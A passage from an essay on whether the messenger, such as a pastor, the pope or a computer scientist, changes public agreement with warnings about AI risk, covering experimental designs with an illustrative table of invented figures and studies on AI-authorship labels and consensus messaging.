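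People who liked the pope and people who disliked him agreed with his statements on AI at similar rates. His views can therefore appeal to people who dislike him, at least when they don't know the views are his. Adding his name might raise agreement among Catholics and lower it among his critics.

### Experiments that change only the speaker

To isolate the speaker's effect, researchers would have to give everyone the same words and randomly vary the name attached to them. They could also vary the wording, to find out whether a religious framing works better from a religious speaker. Suppose that they test a warning about loss of control in four versions and find these invented levels of agreement:

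| | From a pastor | From a computer scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Religious wording | 40% | 30% |
| Secular wording | 45% | 55% |

The two speakers do equally well when averaged over both wordings, at 42.5%, but the pastor gains 10 points with the religious wording and loses 10 with the secular one. A researcher who looked only at the averages would miss this and conclude that the speaker makes no difference. Averaging over the audience could also hide an effect if a pastor's name persuaded evangelicals and put off atheists, so the sample would need plenty of both.

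Researchers could do part of this without deceiving anyone. The evangelical Johnnie Moore and the computer scientist Stuart Russell both signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so they could show people the same text and name either man as a signer. Because the two men also differ in fame and politics, a good experiment would use several religious figures and several scientists.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of pastors' and programmers' warnings about AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field gave AI experts readings by different writers, including Russell, but each writer's text was different, so the effect of the author can't be separated from the effect of the argument.

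The closest well-designed experiment tested messages about ordinary public policies. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed persuasive messages to 1,601 Americans, who were randomly assigned to be told that an AI wrote the text, that a human expert wrote it, or nothing about who wrote it. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* that the messages moved opinion by almost 10 points and that the labels made no difference, even though most participants believed them. The researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people had strong opinions, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes.

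Similarly, positive and negative descriptions of AI's environmental effects changed people's views on regulation and subsidies, but it made little difference whether the speaker was a scientist or a journalist. Appeals to many experts may have a larger effect. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for socially beneficial AI. However, a claim that scientists agree changes the message as well as the messenger, because it adds information.

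These results suggest that a speaker's name may matter less than campaigners expect when readers can see the argument itself. But religion also involves belonging to a community, so an evangelical who doesn't care whether a scientist or a journalist is speaking may still listen more closely to someone from her own church.
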